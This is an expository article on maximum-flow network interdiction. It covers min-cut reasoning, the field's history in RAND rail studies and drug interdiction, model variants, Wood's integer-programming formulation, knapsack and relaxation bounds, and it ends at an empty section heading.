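# Maximum-flow network interdiction: choosing which arcs to remove, from minimum cuts to uncertain capacities

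## Flows, cuts and the two players

Maximum-flow network interdiction is a problem in operations research with two players. The interdictor has a limited budget for removing links from a network. The flow player then sends as much as possible through the remaining links, from a fixed starting point to a fixed end point. The interdictor wants to make that amount as small as possible. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, mention military planning, drug interdiction and the protection of civil infrastructure against terrorism among the uses of this and related models. The problem builds on an older and much easier one, computing the largest flow that a network can carry.

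### Flows and cuts

A network consists of nodes and arcs, which are directed links between nodes. Everything that moves through the network starts at one node, the source s, and ends at another, the sink t. Each arc k has a capacity uₖ, the most it can carry in a unit of time (for example, trains per day or kilograms per month). A flow assigns an amount yₖ to every arc so that no arc carries more than its capacity, 0 ≤ yₖ ≤ uₖ. It must also satisfy conservation, which means that at every node except s and t, the total arriving equals the total leaving. The value of a flow is the net amount that leaves s, which by conservation equals the net amount that reaches t. A maximum flow is a flow with the largest possible value.

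A cut splits the nodes into a source side, which contains s, and a sink side, which contains t. Its capacity is the total capacity of the arcs from the source side to the sink side; arcs in the other direction do not count. A minimum cut is a cut with the smallest capacity.

By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the value of a maximum flow equals the capacity of a minimum cut. The easy half of the proof is that no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut, because every path from s to t must cross from the source side to the sink side on at least one arc of the cut.

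For the other half, take a maximum flow and collect all the nodes to which the source could still send more flow, either along arcs with spare capacity or by cancelling flow that runs the opposite way. The sink cannot be among them, because then the flow would not be maximum, so these nodes form the source side of a cut. Every arc leaving this side must be full and every arc entering it must be empty, since otherwise the collection would include more nodes. The flow across the cut therefore equals the cut's capacity. If a flow and a cut have equal size, both must be optimal, and anyone can check such a pair by addition.

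Two small example networks each have three nodes, s, m and t, with two parallel arcs from s to m and three from m to t. Every arc costs 1 to remove. Since m is the only node besides s and t, each network has just two cuts, one with m on the sink side and one with m on the source side.

| | Capacities, s to m | Capacities, m to t | Cut with m on the sink side | Cut with m on the source side | Maximum flow |
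|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network One | 10, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Network Two | 8, 8 | 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 12 | 12 |

In Network One, a flow of 12 can consist of 8 on the arc of capacity 10, 4 on the arc of capacity 5, and 4 on each of the three arcs into t. In Network Two, a flow of 12 can consist of 6 on each of the first two arcs. Both flows match the cut of capacity 12, so neither network can carry more.

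### Why a minimum cut does not answer the budgeted question

Suppose the interdictor can remove one arc from Network One. The minimum cut is the obvious place to look, since those three arcs are what limits the flow. Removing one of them lowers that cut from 12 to 8 and leaves the other cut at 15, so the remaining flow is 8. Removing the arc of capacity 10, which lies outside the minimum cut, lowers the other cut from 15 to 5, and the remaining flow is only 5. (Removing the arc of capacity 5 would be a poor choice: it leaves 10.)

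The larger cut is the better target because most of its capacity sits in one arc. Royset and Wood prove the general rule. For each cut, the interdictor finds how to spend the budget on its arcs so as to leave the least capacity, then picks the cut with the least left over. In Network One, the larger cut is left with 15 − 10 = 5 and the smaller with 12 − 4 = 8. The rule holds because, by the theorem, the flow remaining after any plan equals the smallest capacity left in any cut. The interdictor therefore minimises over both plans and cuts, and the order of the two minimisations does not matter. In Network Two, the cuts are left with 16 − 8 = 8 and 12 − 4 = 8, so all five possible removals are equally good.

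With two cuts this takes a few seconds. But every node other than s and t can go on either side, so the number of cuts can double with each new node, and checking them one by one soon becomes impractical.

The difficulty disappears if the interdictor wants to stop all flow at the lowest cost. The interdictor can then replace each arc's capacity with its removal cost and find a minimum cut in the new network. This cut is the set of arcs with the lowest total removal cost that separates s from t. In Network One, it consists of the two arcs out of s and costs 2 to remove. Removing the minimum cut by capacity would cost 3, so even in this case the cut that limits the flow can differ from the one that costs least to remove.

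### From Soviet railways to a general model

The study of maximum flows began with interdiction in mind. Harris and Ross (1955) wrote *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities* for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation. They wanted to help rail specialists quickly tell a commander what each of several plans of attack on a rail network would achieve.

Specialists at the time usually treated a network as a set of separate through lines. Harris and Ross objected that bombers could cut every one of those lines and traffic might still get through by other routes. They instead used the railways' operating divisions, which are administrative districts, as nodes. A specialist would estimate how many trains could pass between neighbouring divisions in a day, and assistants with work sheets would compute the most traffic the whole network could move.

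Harris and Ross's model of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had 44 nodes and 105 links, according to Schrijver (2012), *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*. They found that 163,000 tons a day could move west, and they drew a line across the map, "the bottleneck", where the capacity was also 163,000 tons. That flow used only about 58 percent of the capacity in western Russia, partly because much of the network there suited north-south traffic. When the destinations were in Germany, a second bottleneck at the Oder River reduced the total to 152,000 tons.

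The rough computing method pushed as much traffic forward as possible and sent the excess back from any point where it jammed. Schrijver notes that this does not guarantee the best answer. In this case, however, the matching cut proves that 163,000 tons was the maximum for the model, though the model's capacities were estimates that Harris and Ross called tentative.

In *Maximal Flow Through a Network*, Ford and Fulkerson credit Harris with the problem, which they state as finding the largest steady flow between two cities on a rail network. They had already proved the max-flow min-cut theorem in a RAND memorandum, *Notes on Linear Programming* (1954). But in their 1962 book, they write that Harris posed the problem in the spring of 1955, some months after the memorandum. Schrijver points out the discrepancy without resolving it.

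Schrijver also corrects the account of why Harris and Ross studied the Soviet railways. The Pentagon declassified their report in 1999 at his request, and he concludes from it that they wanted a minimum cut, for interdiction, and not a maximum flow. He seems right about the purpose, but the mathematical task they set themselves was to find the traffic pattern with the greatest flow. In one worked case, they assume that certain railway divisions are out of action and recompute the flow. They could evaluate an attack that someone else had chosen, but they had no method for finding the best attack within a budget.

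Richard Wollmer took up that search in a RAND memorandum, *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network* (1963), which looks for the single best link to attack when one force wants to maximise its flow of supplies and the other wants to minimise it. In *Removing Arcs from a Network*, Wollmer (1964) extended the problem to any number n of arcs, asking which n to remove to reduce the maximum flow the most. The motive he gave was peaceful, that a planner might want to know how badly road repairs or traffic accidents could hurt a transport system.

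Wollmer's method represents cuts as routes. It starts with a drawing of the network that has the source at the left edge and the sink at the right. It places a new node in each region of the drawing, including the regions above and below the network, and joins neighbouring regions with a new arc across each original one. The new arc's length equals the original's capacity. Every route from the top region to the bottom one then crosses the arcs of exactly one cut, and its length is that cut's capacity. Removing n arcs is equivalent to setting n lengths to zero, and the aim is to make the shortest route as short as possible. Network One has two routes, of lengths 15 and 12. Setting one length to zero can reduce the first to 5 or the second to 8, so the best arc to remove is the one with capacity 10.

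To find the best choice in a larger network, Wollmer's algorithm keeps several labels at each new node: the shortest distance with no length set to zero, the shortest distance with at most one length set to zero, and so on up to n. It updates the labels until none can be improved. The method requires a network that can be drawn on a flat page with no crossing arcs and with both the source and sink on the outside, and many real networks cannot be drawn this way.

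Military work continued through the Vietnam War. Cormican (1995), in *Computational Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Network Interdiction Problems*, reviews it and complains that almost all of it was specific to one application and hard to adapt. He wrote this thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, where drug smuggling into the United States had given the problem a new use. He credits Steinrauf (1991) and Kevin Wood (1993), his thesis adviser, with overcoming these limits. Both write the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This form does not depend on a flat drawing of the network, and Wood's version needs only small changes to cover two-way links or the removal of nodes. The integer-program form relies on linear-programming duality, a pairing of maximisation and minimisation problems from which Dantzig and Fulkerson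 (1955), in *On the Max Flow Min Cut Theorem of Networks*, had derived the max-flow min-cut theorem.

### Who moves first, and who wants what

Cormican illustrates the contest with two cocaine routes from Colombia to Miami, one able to carry 10 kilograms a month and the other 20. If the police can close one leg of either route, they should close a leg of the larger one, and 10 kilograms still arrive. If they have $2 million, and closing the smaller route costs $1 million and the larger $3 million, they can afford to close only the smaller one, and 20 kilograms arrive. In both cases the smugglers see what the police have done and use the route that is still open.

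The interdictor first chooses a plan, meaning a set of arcs whose total interdiction cost stays within the budget. The flow player sees the plan and then routes a maximum flow through the remaining arcs. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower responds. The interdictor looks for the plan x that minimizes g(x), the maximum flow that remains after x is carried out. Secrecy has no value in this model because the interdictor already judges every plan by the flow player's best reply to it.

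The problem changes if the players move in a different order. For example, *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) mentions a version in which the flow player must commit to a routing before any arcs are removed.

Cormican describes his approach as "not game-theoretic" because he reserves the term for contests in which each side weighs the probabilities of the other's actions. Elsewhere the word "game" is often used more broadly and includes problems with a leader and a follower, but the mathematics is the same.

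The basic problem is also zero-sum, meaning the interdictor loses whatever the flow player gains, so one number measures the outcome for both. A given interdiction plan may leave many different maximum flows, but they all have the same value, so the interdictor does not need to predict which one the flow player will choose.

This is still a strong assumption. A smuggler who fears arrest may prefer a smaller, safer shipment to the largest one. Even when the two sides are strictly opposed, flow may be the wrong measure. Wollmer's 1963 memorandum already covers the case of an enemy with a limited number of trains, where the best target is the link whose loss forces those trains onto the longest routes.

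Papers on network interdiction use "attacker" and "defender" inconsistently. In the survey by Ausiello, Balzotti and colleagues (2026), *Interdiction in network maximum flow and related problems*, the attacker disables arcs and the defender copes with the damage. *Exact algorithms for solving a Euclidean maximum flow network interdiction problem*, a study of attacks anywhere on the map, likewise uses "defender" for the operator who maximises flow. Other papers reverse the labels, so that the attacker sends forces through the network and the defender spends a budget on reducing the capacities of arcs in their way. A theorem about the defender's best strategy can therefore concern either player, and readers can tell which by checking who routes the flow. The terms "interdictor" and "flow player" avoid the ambiguity.

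## Deciding what can be removed, at what cost and toward what goal

To apply the basic problem, a planner has to represent a real system as nodes, arcs, capacities and interdiction costs. Even capacity can be defined in more than one way. For a drug route, Cormican suggests it could be either the most that traffickers can move in a given period without attracting the police or the most that their few vessels and crews can carry. Chauhan (2019), in *Robust Maximum Flow Network Interdiction Problem*, distinguishes physical capacity from capacity as the traffickers perceive it, and considers the second harder to estimate. Interdiction costs can be simpler. In military uses, Royset and Wood expect them to be small whole numbers, such as the one, two or three sorties needed to ensure that a bridge is destroyed.

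### Nodes, two-way links and several terminals

In the basic problem the interdictor can only remove arcs, but a planner may also want to attack a node, such as a road junction or a port. The standard construction splits node i into two nodes, i′ and i″, with a single arc from i′ to i″. Arcs that led into i now lead into i′, and arcs that left i now leave i″. The new arc has the node's capacity and removal cost, so removing it is equivalent to removing the node.

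Suppose m in Network One is a junction that can handle only 9 units. Splitting it adds a third cut, with capacity 9, and the maximum flow falls from 12 to 9. If the junction costs 1 to remove, it is the best target for a budget of 1, because removing it stops all flow. If it costs 3, removing both arcs out of s is better, because that has the same effect and costs 2. Cormican expects node attacks to be most useful when nodes have no more capacity than arcs, or when the network has few nodes relative to arcs. He warns that splitting every node of a large network can slow the computation substantially.

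Most roads carry traffic both ways. A two-way link becomes two arcs in opposite directions, each with the link's full capacity. This does not double what the link can contribute, because opposite flows on it cancel. A single removal decision closes both arcs, and the interdictor pays once. (In the basic problem, two separate decisions at the full price each would lead to the same remaining flow, since a cut counts only the arc that runs from the source side to the sink side.)

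Supply networks often have several depots and destinations, so the planner adds a super-source with an arc to every depot and a super-sink with an arc from every destination. In Chauhan's thesis and in Preston (1972), *Interdiction of a Transportation Network*, these extra arcs have unlimited capacity and the interdictor cannot remove them. If a depot has limited stock, the planner can set the capacity of its extra arc to that amount.

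The construction lets any source supply any sink, so it fails when particular goods must travel between particular places. It also fails for the problem in *The multi-terminal maximum-flow network-interdiction problem*, in which the flow player sends as much as possible among three or more groups of nodes. That problem needs its own model because no group is only a source or only a sink.

Some arcs may be off limits for political or tactical reasons. Cormican gives them an infinite interdiction cost, though with a fixed budget any cost above the budget works equally well. The remaining maximum flow can't fall below what these arcs could carry from s to t by themselves. If they include a complete route from s to t, no budget is large enough to stop all flow.

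### Several kinds of resource

An attack may need aircraft, fuel and reconnaissance teams, and a surplus of one cannot always make up for a shortage of another. Let xₖ = 1 if the plan removes arc k and xₖ = 0 if it does not. If removing arc k takes rₖₚ units of resource p, and Rₚ units are available, the plan must satisfy

Σₖ rₖₚxₖ ≤ Rₚ for every resource p.

For example, if each bridge takes two sorties and one reconnaissance team, an interdictor with ten sorties and three teams can destroy three bridges and has four sorties left over.

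This version, which Chauhan uses, treats the resources as complements. *A Dynamic Network Interdiction Problem* (Lunday and Sherali, 2010) treats them as substitutes. The interdictor has a limit on each resource as well as a money budget. Each resource removes a percentage of an arc's capacity, and the percentages are added, up to a maximum of 100. An arc of capacity 10 that loses 40 percent to patrol boats and 30 percent to aircraft therefore keeps 3. Adding the percentages seems doubtful when the boats and aircraft watch the same traffic. If the aircraft stop 30 percent of what gets past the boats, 4.2 units get through instead of 3.

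### Full removal, partial damage and attacks on an area

Kallemyn's *Modeling Network Interdiction Tasks* counts diversion, disruption and delay, as well as destruction, among the possible results of an attack. Models usually remove arcs completely, though, and this can represent quite complicated situations. Ghare, Montgomery and Turner (1971), in *Optimal interdiction policy for a flow network*, began with a commander who wants to reduce the flow of war material to an enemy on several battlefields. They showed that this problem is equivalent to choosing which arcs to remove from one network within a resource limit.

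A year earlier, McMasters and Mustin (1970) had allowed partial damage to arcs in *Optimal interdiction of a supply network*. In their model, the cost of attacking an arc is a linear function of the capacity it loses, and every arc keeps some positive minimum capacity.

Suppose that an arc can be partially damaged, so that spending half its removal cost takes away half its capacity, with no minimum expenditure. Cormican describes a version of this kind by Phillips (1992). With a budget of 0.5, the maximum flow in Network One stays at 12 under full removal but can be reduced to 10 under partial damage. With a budget of 1.5, it can be reduced to 5 under full removal and 2.5 under partial damage. The two versions give the same result with a budget of 1 or 2. On these terms, allowing partial damage never leaves the interdictor worse off, because removing an arc completely is still allowed.

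A minimum capacity can limit the effect of an attack and even change which arc is best to attack. Suppose the arc of capacity 10 cannot fall below 6, perhaps because trucks can ford the river beside a destroyed bridge. Spending the whole budget of 1 on that arc now leaves a flow of 11. If the other arcs have no such minimum, removing an arc into t is better for the interdictor because it leaves a flow of 8.

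Preston replaced the linear relation with diminishing returns. If an arc has original capacity u and minimum capacity l, then after k aircraft attack it the capacity is

l + (u − l)e^(−bk),

where b measures the arc's vulnerability. If l = 0 and each aircraft halves an arc's capacity, the best use of three aircraft in Network One is to send two against the arc of capacity 10 and one against the arc of capacity 5. Each arc keeps 2.5, so the remaining flow is 5, the same as after a single complete removal. Linear damage favours finishing off the most rewarding arc in a cut before starting on the next, whereas diminishing returns favour spreading the attack across the cut. In both cases, the whole effort belongs in one cut.

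Wollmer (1969), in *Algorithms for Targeting Strikes in a Lines-of-Communication (LOC) Network*, required only that an arc's capacity never increase with the number of strikes. Chauhan allows a short list of damage levels, such as 50 and 100 percent, each with its own cost, and the interdictor picks at most one level per arc. This can represent a bridge that costs much more to destroy than to damage, or a target where most of the cost lies in reaching it.

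In all these versions, the interdictor chooses particular arcs. In *Exact algorithms for solving a Euclidean maximum flow network interdiction problem*, the interdictor can instead attack any point on a map. The capacity an arc loses depends on its distance from the attack, so one attack may weaken several arcs. If the two arcs out of s in Network Two run close together, an attack between them that takes 60 percent of the capacity from each leaves a maximum flow of 6.4, less than the 8 left by removing any single arc.

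The problem includes ordinary arc removal as a special case, so it is at least as hard, and the interdictor has infinitely many places to choose from. The study tested two methods. Both solve a series of integer programs that give lower bounds on the smallest maximum flow an attack can leave, and derive plans that give upper bounds. The method that divides the map into pieces tended to close the gap between the bounds much faster than the one that approximates the damage curves with straight lines. This model looks more natural than arc removal for bombs or storms, whose effects cover an area, but the planner must know how damage falls off with distance.

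### Three goals

The planner can pursue any of three goals, where g(x) is again the remaining flow under plan x:

- **Least flow within a budget.** This is the basic problem, with a budget of R.
- **Least cost to reach a target.** Find the cheapest plan for which g(x) is at most some target T.
- **The cost-flow frontier.** Find every pair of cost and remaining flow that no other plan dominates. A plan dominates another if it is no worse on either measure and strictly better on at least one.

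For the two example networks, the frontiers are as follows.

| Interdiction cost | Remaining flow, Network One | Remaining flow, Network Two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the target is a flow of at most 6, the cost is 1 in Network One and 2 in Network Two. If the target is zero, the problem is again the easy one of finding a cut with the lowest total removal cost.

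The budget goal suits a planner whose aircraft or patrols are already assigned, while the target goal suits one who knows how much the opponent needs. Preston notes that guerrillas with local support need fewer pounds of supplies per man per day than a conventional army. Stopping part of the flow may therefore cripple an army but barely affect guerrillas on the same roads.

Royset and Wood recommend the whole frontier for a commander who must plan before knowing what resources will be available. It also helps a commander who wants to weigh results against cost or risk when these are hard to build into the model. A steep drop from one row to the next shows where a little more money would matter most.

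If the planner can put a dollar value on both flow and attacks, they can choose a single point on the frontier. Preston assumes that each aircraft costs C dollars and each unit of lost capacity is worth D dollars, and looks for the largest net benefit. He warns that a planner who stops adding aircraft once the next one would reduce the flow by C/D or less may stop too early, because the gain from one more aircraft can rise when a different cut becomes the smallest.

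Network Two has this property even with full removal. The first removal reduces the flow by 4 and the second by 8. If each removal costs the equivalent of 5 units of flow, an interdictor following the rule would remove nothing. But two removals cost the equivalent of 10 units and reduce the flow by 12, so the interdictor should make both.

### Assumptions behind the predicted flow

The basic problem also depends on several assumptions about the attack and the opponent. Chauhan lists most of them and relaxes the assumption that capacities and costs are known. In Network One, an interdictor with a budget of 1 removes the arc of capacity 10 and expects a remaining flow of 5. The examples below show how that prediction could be wrong.

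| Assumption | Example of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack succeeds completely | The attack misses | The flow stays at 12 |
| Destruction is immediate | The arc closes 10 days into a 30-day period | The flow averages about 7.3 |
| No repair happens within the planning period | The flow player reopens the arc after 15 of the 30 days | The flow averages 8.5 |
| Arcs work independently | Debris also blocks the arc of capacity 5 | The flow is 0 |
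| The flow player opens no new routes | A new arc of capacity 3 appears from s to m | The flow is 8 |
| Capacities and costs are known | The other arc out of s has capacity 9 instead of 5 | The flow is 9, and removing an arc into t would have left 8 |
| Only transport limits the flow | The source has only 6 units to send | The flow is 5, but it was only 6 before the attack |
| All flow is one commodity | The original 12 units include 5 of ammunition | The flow is 5, but all the ammunition can still arrive |

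Most of these failures mean that the interdictor achieves less than the model predicts, but dependence between arcs can make the model too pessimistic. If both arcs out of s in Network Two cross the same bridge, one attack on the bridge stops all flow, although stopping it costs 2 in the model. A planner who notices this can represent the bridge as a single arc.

The total flow after an attack may not be enough to identify which assumption failed. A flow of 8 in Network One could mean that the flow player has opened a new route, or that the surviving arc out of s had a capacity of 8 all along. Timing helps distinguish some other cases, because the flow never drops after a missed attack but drops and then recovers after a repair.

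Some models relax these assumptions. *Stochastic network interdiction* minimises the expected maximum flow when attacks can fail, and *Efficiently Interdicting a Time-Expanded Transshipment Network* (Derbes, 1997) uses a network that represents time explicitly. Chauhan defends the usual assumption about repair by arguing that rebuilding takes much longer than the planning period. Wollmer included repair in a target's value, which he defined as the repair cost plus the repair time multiplied by the rise in the opponent's operating cost. If repair costs are equal, a bridge whose loss costs the opponent 3 a day for 20 days is a better target than a rail yard whose loss costs 10 a day for 4 days.

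## Turning the two-player problem into one integer program

Integer-programming software optimises a single objective, but the interdictor tries to minimise the flow while the flow player tries to maximise it. Linear-programming duality replaces the flow player's maximisation with a minimisation that has the same optimal value, so both players' decisions fit into one minimisation. Bentoumi, Furini and colleagues (2025), in *Integer linear programming formulations for the maximum flow blocker problem*, credit Kevin Wood's *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993) with the first two-level model of the problem and with a technique for merging the levels.

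Let v be the value of the flow. The two-level model is

minimise over x the maximum over y of v,

where y conserves flow at every node except s and t, and

0 ≤ yₖ ≤ uₖ(1 − xₖ) for every arc k,
Σₖ rₖxₖ ≤ R, with every xₖ equal to 0 or 1.

Removing arc k (xₖ = 1) therefore sets its capacity to zero.

### The flow player's problem as a cut

Fix a plan x. What remains is an ordinary maximum-flow problem, and its dual takes only a few lines to build. Give every node i a label αᵢ, with αₛ = 0 and αₜ = 1. Give every arc k, running from i to j, a number qₖ that is at least zero and at least αⱼ − αᵢ. Then any flow of value v satisfies

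v = Σₖ (αⱼ − αᵢ)yₖ ≤ Σₖ qₖyₖ ≤ Σₖ uₖ(1 − xₖ)qₖ.

The equality holds because every unit entering node i adds αᵢ to the sum and every unit leaving it subtracts αᵢ, so only the labels of s and t survive. The first inequality uses the condition on qₖ, and the second uses the capacities. Every choice of labels therefore gives an upper limit on the flow, and the dual problem is to find the lowest one:

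minimise Σₖ uₖ(1 − xₖ)qₖ
subject to αᵢ − αⱼ + qₖ ≥ 0 for every arc k = (i, j), αₛ = 0, αₜ = 1 and qₖ ≥ 0.

By duality, this lowest limit equals the maximum flow.

If every label is 0 or 1, the labels describe a cut, with nodes labelled 0 on the source side and nodes labelled 1 on the sink side. The arcs that cross from the source side to the sink side have qₖ = 1. The objective is the capacity the plan leaves in that cut.

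Fractional labels can't give a lower objective than the best cut. If we draw a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and put every node whose label is below it on the source side, arc k crosses from the source side to the sink side with probability at most qₖ. The average capacity of the random cut is therefore no larger than the objective, and at least one possible cut has capacity no larger than that average. Cormican gives the formal reason, that the constraints are totally unimodular. Every square block of their coefficients has determinant −1, 0 or 1, which forces the corner solutions to be whole numbers.

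### Removing the products

When the plan x is allowed to vary again, the interdictor minimises over x and the dual minimises over α and q, so the two steps merge into one minimisation. Its objective is no longer linear, because it contains xₖqₖ, a product of two variables.

Zhang, Lee and Modiano (2019), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Computing Networks*, write out the algebra for removing such products, in an approach they model on Wood's. A new variable βₖ takes the place of (1 − xₖ)qₖ in the objective, with the constraints

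βₖ ≥ qₖ − xₖ and βₖ ≥ 0.

If the arc stays, xₖ = 0 and the minimisation makes βₖ equal to qₖ. If the interdictor removes it, xₖ = 1 and βₖ is 0. In both cases βₖ equals the product it replaced, but this depends on xₖ being 0 or 1. If xₖ and qₖ are both one half, the product is one quarter but βₖ can be zero.

The variable qₖ is now unnecessary. On a removed arc, raising qₖ to 1 costs nothing, so it is safe to set qₖ = βₖ + xₖ everywhere and substitute. The result is Wood's integer program:

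minimise Σₖ uₖβₖ
subject to αᵢ − αⱼ + βₖ + xₖ ≥ 0 for every arc k = (i, j),
Σₖ rₖxₖ ≤ R,
αₛ = 0, αₜ = 1, and every variable equal to 0 or 1.

| Variable | Value 1 | Value 0 |
|---|---|---|
| αᵢ | Node i is on the sink side | Node i is on the source side |
| xₖ | The interdictor removes arc k | Arc k stays |
| βₖ | Arc k stays and counts towards the cut | Arc k adds nothing to the remaining flow |

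The arc constraint matters only when i is on the source side and j is on the sink side. It then becomes βₖ + xₖ ≥ 1, so the interdictor must either use rₖ of the budget to remove the arc or add its capacity uₖ to the objective. On every other arc, both variables can be zero.

For Network One with a budget of 1, the optimal solution puts m on the sink side (αₘ = 1), so both arcs out of s cross the cut. The arc of capacity 10 has x = 1 and the arc of capacity 5 has β = 1. The arcs into t join two nodes with the same label, so x and β are both 0 on them, and the objective is 5.

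The program stays fairly small even for large networks. With 1,000 nodes and 5,000 arcs, it has about 11,000 variables and 5,001 constraints, although the network has far too many cuts to list. Only the xₖ must be explicitly required to be whole numbers, because once they are fixed, the rest is a minimum-cut problem.

That last property can fail in variants. Zhang and colleagues study computing networks in which a server must process every unit of traffic somewhere along its route. In one of their examples, traffic has to cross the same link both before and after processing, so the maximum flow is 1 although the minimum cut is 2. In such a network, the variables that describe the cut must be allowed to take fractional values. If the modeller restricts them to whole numbers, the solver minimises the capacity of a cut, which may be larger than the maximum flow.

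Other changes are easier. For a two-way link, the same xₖ appears in the constraints for both directions. To reach a target flow T at least cost, we swap the objective and the budget constraint, minimising Σₖ rₖxₖ subject to Σₖ uₖβₖ ≤ T. Bentoumi and colleagues call this the maximum flow blocker problem and show how to obtain optimal solutions to it from solutions to the budgeted problem, and vice versa.

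### Charging for flow on removed arcs

There is a second way to write the flow player's problem, which Royset and Wood credit to Cormican, Morton and Wood's 1998 paper *Stochastic network interdiction*. Removed arcs keep their full capacity, but the flow player pays a penalty of 1 for every unit sent along one:

maximise v − Σₖ xₖyₖ
subject to conservation and 0 ≤ yₖ ≤ uₖ for every arc k.

This small penalty has the same effect as destroying the arc because each unit of flow adds only 1 to the flow player's objective, however long its route. Any flow can be split into routes from s to t and possibly some closed loops. Each unit on a route that uses a removed arc adds 1 and incurs a penalty of at least 1, so the flow player loses nothing by dropping that route. Loops add nothing, so dropping them can't hurt either. Only flow that avoids the removed arcs is then left, and its value is at most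 g(x), the remaining flow. The flow player can also achieve g(x) by avoiding removed arcs from the start. The two forms therefore agree for every plan that removes arcs completely.

A smaller penalty would not work. If the plan removes the arc of capacity 10 in Network One and the penalty is one half, the flow player still sends 12 units, 7 of them on the removed arc, and the objective is 12 − 3.5 = 8.5 instead of 5.

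With a penalty of exactly 1, the flow player may be indifferent between using the removed arc and leaving it empty. In the same example, sending 5 units on the surviving arc gives 5, and sending another 7 on the removed arc also gives 12 − 7 = 5. A solver may return the second flow, but the remaining flow is still the objective value, 5, not the 12 units that appear to reach t.

The penalised form leads to Wood's program more directly. Because x now appears only in the inner objective, taking the dual moves it into the constraints, as αⱼ − αᵢ ≤ βₖ + xₖ, and no product arises. Royset and Wood derive the program this way. In his thesis, Cormican works in the opposite direction. He fixes the plan in Wood's program and takes the dual to get the penalised form.

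Fixed capacities have another advantage, since the set of possible flows no longer depends on the plan. Any one flow therefore gives a lower limit for every plan at once:

g(x) ≥ v − Σₖ xₖyₖ.

In Network Two, the flow player can send 6 units on each arc out of s and 4 on each arc into t, for a total of 12. No arc carries more than 6, so removing any one arc leaves at least 12 − 6 = 6 units. Decomposition methods collect such limits until they find a good plan.

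In some other interdiction problems, choosing the penalty is itself a research topic. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (Croella, Furini and colleagues, 2026) studies an interdictor who removes arcs to lengthen an opponent's shortest routes. The usual model adds a penalty to the length of each removed arc. The penalty must cover the detour that the opponent would otherwise take, and that detour depends on which other arcs the interdictor can remove. The paper's program solved 52 of 229 test problems within 30 minutes when every arc had the same large penalty, and 190 when it used the strongest of the paper's quickly computable penalties. Maximum-flow interdiction avoids this difficulty because the gain from a unit of flow is known in advance.

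### Choosing a cut, then filling a knapsack

Fixing the labels in Wood's program, instead of the plan, gives a second reading of it. The labels fix a cut C, and the interdictor only has to decide which of its arcs to remove:

maximise Σ uₖxₖ over the arcs of C, subject to Σ rₖxₖ ≤ R.

Choosing which arcs to remove from a cut C is a knapsack problem, in which a packer chooses the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The items are arcs, their values are capacities and their weights are removal costs. Subtracting the best total value from the capacity of C gives the least capacity the interdictor can leave in that cut. Royset and Wood prove that the interdictor can find the best attack by solving one knapsack problem per cut and taking the smallest result.

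In Network One every removal costs 1, so the best packing is simply the largest arcs that the budget allows.

| Budget | Capacity left in the cut out of s (10, 5) | Capacity left in the cut into t (4, 4, 4) | Remaining flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Unequal costs make it less obvious which routes to close. Chauhan gives an example with three separate routes, A, B and C, which have capacities of 100, 120 and 110 and cost 5, 6 and 5 to close. The interdictor's budget of 14 covers any two routes but not all three, which would cost 16. The best pair to close is B and C, which costs 11 and leaves a flow of 100. The remaining 3 is too little to close A. Ranking the routes by capacity per unit of cost puts C first (22) but leaves A and B tied (20 each), and breaking the tie in favor of closing A would let 120 units through.

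Royset and Wood expect each knapsack problem to be manageable in military uses. In Wood's program, the solver searches through the cuts.

The knapsack reading also makes a plan easier to explain. The labels in the solution identify a cut, and removing any arc outside that cut is wasted. As in Network One, this cut need not be the original minimum cut. Bentoumi and colleagues give an example with 9 nodes, 17 arcs and a maximum flow of 36, where the goal is to reduce the flow to 23 or less. The cheapest plan removes two arcs, only one of which belongs to the original minimum cut they show. It leaves a flow of 18, well below the target, because arcs must be removed whole and no cheaper plan meets the target.

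### What the linear relaxation does with half an arc

Solvers for integer programs usually begin with an easier problem, the linear relaxation, in which each variable can take any value from 0 to 1. Its optimal value, called the relaxation bound, is a lower limit on the remaining flow. If the bound is close to the true optimum, the solver can rule out most plans quickly.

Take Network Two with a budget of 1, where the best real plan leaves 8. Give m the label one half. Every arc in the network now joins two nodes whose labels differ by one half, so each needs βₖ + xₖ ≥ ½. Setting x = ½ on the two arcs out of s satisfies their constraints and uses up the budget. The three arcs into t need β = ½ each, and the objective is

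½ × (4 + 4 + 4) = 6.

No fractional plan does better, because the flow with 6 units on each arc out of s still applies. Each arc in that flow carries at most 6 units, so spreading a budget of 1 across the arcs removes at most 6 of the 12 units.

The fractional solution is the average of two integer solutions. The first uses the cut out of s and removes both arcs, which costs 2 and leaves no flow. The second uses the cut into t and removes nothing, which costs 0 and leaves a flow of 12. The average cost is 1, which is within the budget, and the average flow is 6. But neither integer solution is a useful plan, since the first costs twice the budget and the second leaves the network unchanged.

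On a graph of remaining flow against cost, the bound of 6 lies on the straight line between the two outer points of Network Two's cost-flow frontier, (0, 12) and (2, 0). The actual middle point, (1, 8), lies above that line. The relaxation can average any mixture of plans whose average cost is within the budget, so its bound is exact where the frontier shows diminishing returns and too low where a later removal reduces the flow more than an earlier one. Network One shows diminishing returns, since the first removal reduces the flow by 7 and the second by 5. Its relaxation bound for a budget of 1 is 5, the true optimum.

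In the relaxation of the penalised form, setting x = ½ on both arcs out of s leaves their capacities at 8 and applies a penalty of one half to each unit that crosses. All 12 units can still cross, for a total penalty of 6. Damaging half of each arc's capacity would instead leave capacities of 4 and 4, and a flow of 8. Penalising flow and reducing capacity therefore give different results for fractional removals, although they agree for whole ones. For this reason, when Zhang and colleagues model partial damage in computing networks, they keep the products in the objective, and the resulting problem is hard to solve even with no whole-number variables.

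The true optimum here is a third higher than the bound, and the gap can be much larger. *The Maximum Flow Network Interdiction Problem* (2008) proves that no constant limits the ratio of the optimum to the bound.

### Modelling errors and how to find them

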